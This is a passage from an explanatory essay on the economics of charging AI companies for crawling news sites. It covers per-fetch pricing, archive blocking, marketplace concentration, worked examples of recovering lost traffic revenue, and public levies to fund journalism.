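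It proposes seven principles. Hosting companies shouldn't switch charging on by default, and sites should be able to treat a commercial AI company differently from a researcher, or slow heavy traffic instead of blocking it. Refusing to pay shouldn't make an otherwise lawful use illegal. The systems should also use open standards, support payments to groups of creators and avoid surveillance. Avoiding surveillance conflicts with pay per use, which depends on tracking an article from the crawler to the answer.

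Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, thinks the dangers that Creative Commons lists make such systems plainly bad, and that the principles have no chance of protecting an open web. That seems too pessimistic about charging itself, since a publisher can exempt a university or a library. Archives are harder to exempt because a free public copy undermines the price of the original, which gives publishers a reason to exclude even institutions they support. In June 2026, Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reported that hundreds of American local news sites were limiting the Internet Archive's ability to save their stories. Large publishers had started doing so because they feared AI companies would take the articles from the archive instead. An archive could perhaps agree to save pages immediately but wait a year before showing them.

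New AI companies may find a charge harder to afford than Google or OpenAI would. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, argued in July 2025 that a marketplace could instead help startups, because they could buy content they could never negotiate for and large companies could no longer take it for free.

How much a startup would pay depends on what it is building. At $0.004 a page, a company that fetches a million pages to answer questions pays $4,000, which is far easier to afford than a flat licence worth millions. One that wants to index a billion pages pays $4 million before it has any customers. Publishers that depend on search have to let Google access their pages for free, so the charge would fall on its challengers.

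The group also worries about Cloudflare, which enforces the blocks and runs the marketplace. If publishers and AI companies came to depend on it, Cloudflare could favour some buyers or raise its fees. Competing systems from Amazon and TollBit reduce that risk. Open standards that let publishers move their prices and payment records elsewhere would also reduce it.

A charge per fetch may also reward rewriting stories more than original reporting. If crawlers fetch a newspaper's six-month investigation 10,000 times at $0.004 each, the newspaper earns $40. A site that publishes 1,000 rewritten stories a day and sells each one once at the same price earns as much in ten days. Charging by use instead doesn't automatically solve this. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) found no clear evidence that existing payments reflect how relevant a source was to the answer. Still, advertising has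 rewarded cheap, popular pages for years, and an AI company that can recognise a rewrite may be more selective about what it pays for than an advertiser paying for clicks.

### The charge that would replace lost income

A publisher can calculate the charge per access that would recover its lost revenue by multiplying its lost visits by its revenue per visit, then dividing by the number of accesses that AI companies pay for.

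Suppose a large newspaper loses 250,000 visits a month, each worth 2 cents, for a total of $5,000. If AI companies pay for 500,000 accesses a month, the newspaper would have to charge 1 cent per access to replace that revenue. If they pay for only a tenth of those accesses and get the rest without paying, it would have to charge 10 cents. The newspaper also has to decide how many of the lost visits to attribute to AI.

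| Visits lost to AI | 500,000 paid accesses | 50,000 paid accesses |
|---|---|---|
| All 250,000 | 1 cent | 10 cents |
| A third of them | 0.33 cents | 3.3 cents |

The answer varies by a factor of three depending on what caused the lost traffic, and by a factor of ten depending on what share of crawlers pay. A newspaper that wants to recover its losses may therefore gain more from getting more crawlers to pay than from measuring those losses exactly.

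A newspaper can't simply raise its price to make up for the AI companies that don't pay. If half of the remaining buyers leave when the charge reaches 10 cents, the newspaper has to charge the rest 20 cents to collect the same amount, and more of them may leave. A charge based on lost traffic could also fall on the wrong company. If Google's AI Overviews caused most of the loss but only OpenAI paid for access, OpenAI would be compensating the newspaper for readers lost to Google.

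The regional newspaper would need 12,000 paid accesses a month at $0.004 each to recover the $48 a month it loses to overviews. A busy site may get that many, but the money would only replace lost income and would not pay for additional reporting.

### Why the buyer may owe less, or more

An AI company will pay for what an article adds to its product. It has no reason to pay for the newspaper's loss in itself, which can be much larger or smaller than that value.

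The newspaper's guide to school holidays may lose thousands of visits to AI answers, but an AI company would pay almost nothing for it because the council publishes the same dates for free. The newspaper also put the water company's internal documents online with its investigation. That page has few visits to lose, but an AI service for investors might pay well for the documents.

The gap between what publishers lose and what the AI company gains is widest for news that many outlets report. The company has to learn a fact only once, which is why Mobius and colleagues would index it only once. But every publisher that reported the fact may lose readers to the AI's answer, so their combined losses can exceed what the fact is worth to the company.

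The large newspaper's past losses are also a poor guide to the lowest price it should accept. If it blocked every AI crawler, chatbots would still answer most questions from other sources, and perhaps only 50,000 of its 250,000 lost visits would return. Allowing access therefore costs it $1,000 a month, or 0.2 cents for each of the 500,000 accesses. If AI companies value an access at 0.5 cents and agree to pay 0.4 cents, the newspaper earns $2,000 a month. It should take the deal, even though this is $3,000 less than it lost.

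### Levies and subsidies

A market price won't cover that $3,000 or pay the newspaper for the benefit its reporting brings to people who don't read it. In a 2026 Ethosfera interview, *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz argues that AI companies should pay for what they take and that governments should help fund news because it is a public good.

A levy on AI companies could supply the public money. Suppose they earn $10 billion a year in a country with 10,000 journalists. A 1% levy would raise $100 million, or $10,000 per journalist. If the fund pays publishers by the number of journalists they employ, as Google's Canadian money mostly does, a regional newspaper with 12 reporters would get $120,000 a year. It would have to sell 30 million fetches a year at $0.004 each to earn as much. The newspaper could leave its pages open to researchers and archives, and it wouldn't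 have to catch disguised crawlers or count citations.

A government that funds newspapers could threaten to cut off one whose investigation it dislikes, or define journalism so that its critics don't qualify. The interviewer, Elena Herrero-Beaumont, said that government advertising in Spain can make up 16% of a media company's revenue and leaves a lot of room for such pressure. Stiglitz prefers direct support with independent oversight, and cites Sweden and the UK as countries where public media have earned more trust than private outlets. Scandinavian countries often support a second newspaper in a town, so that public money doesn't create a single official voice. Stiglitz is not optimistic about such policies in the United States.

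A levy would also charge an AI company that writes software code as much as one that answers questions about the news, unless the law separated their revenues. It needs legislation, whereas a publisher can already post a price. Li asks whether governments should subsidise publishers, regulate access or tax the companies in between, and suggests that even rough estimates would help them choose. Without such estimates, a government would have little basis for setting the levy at 1% rather than 0.1% or 5%.
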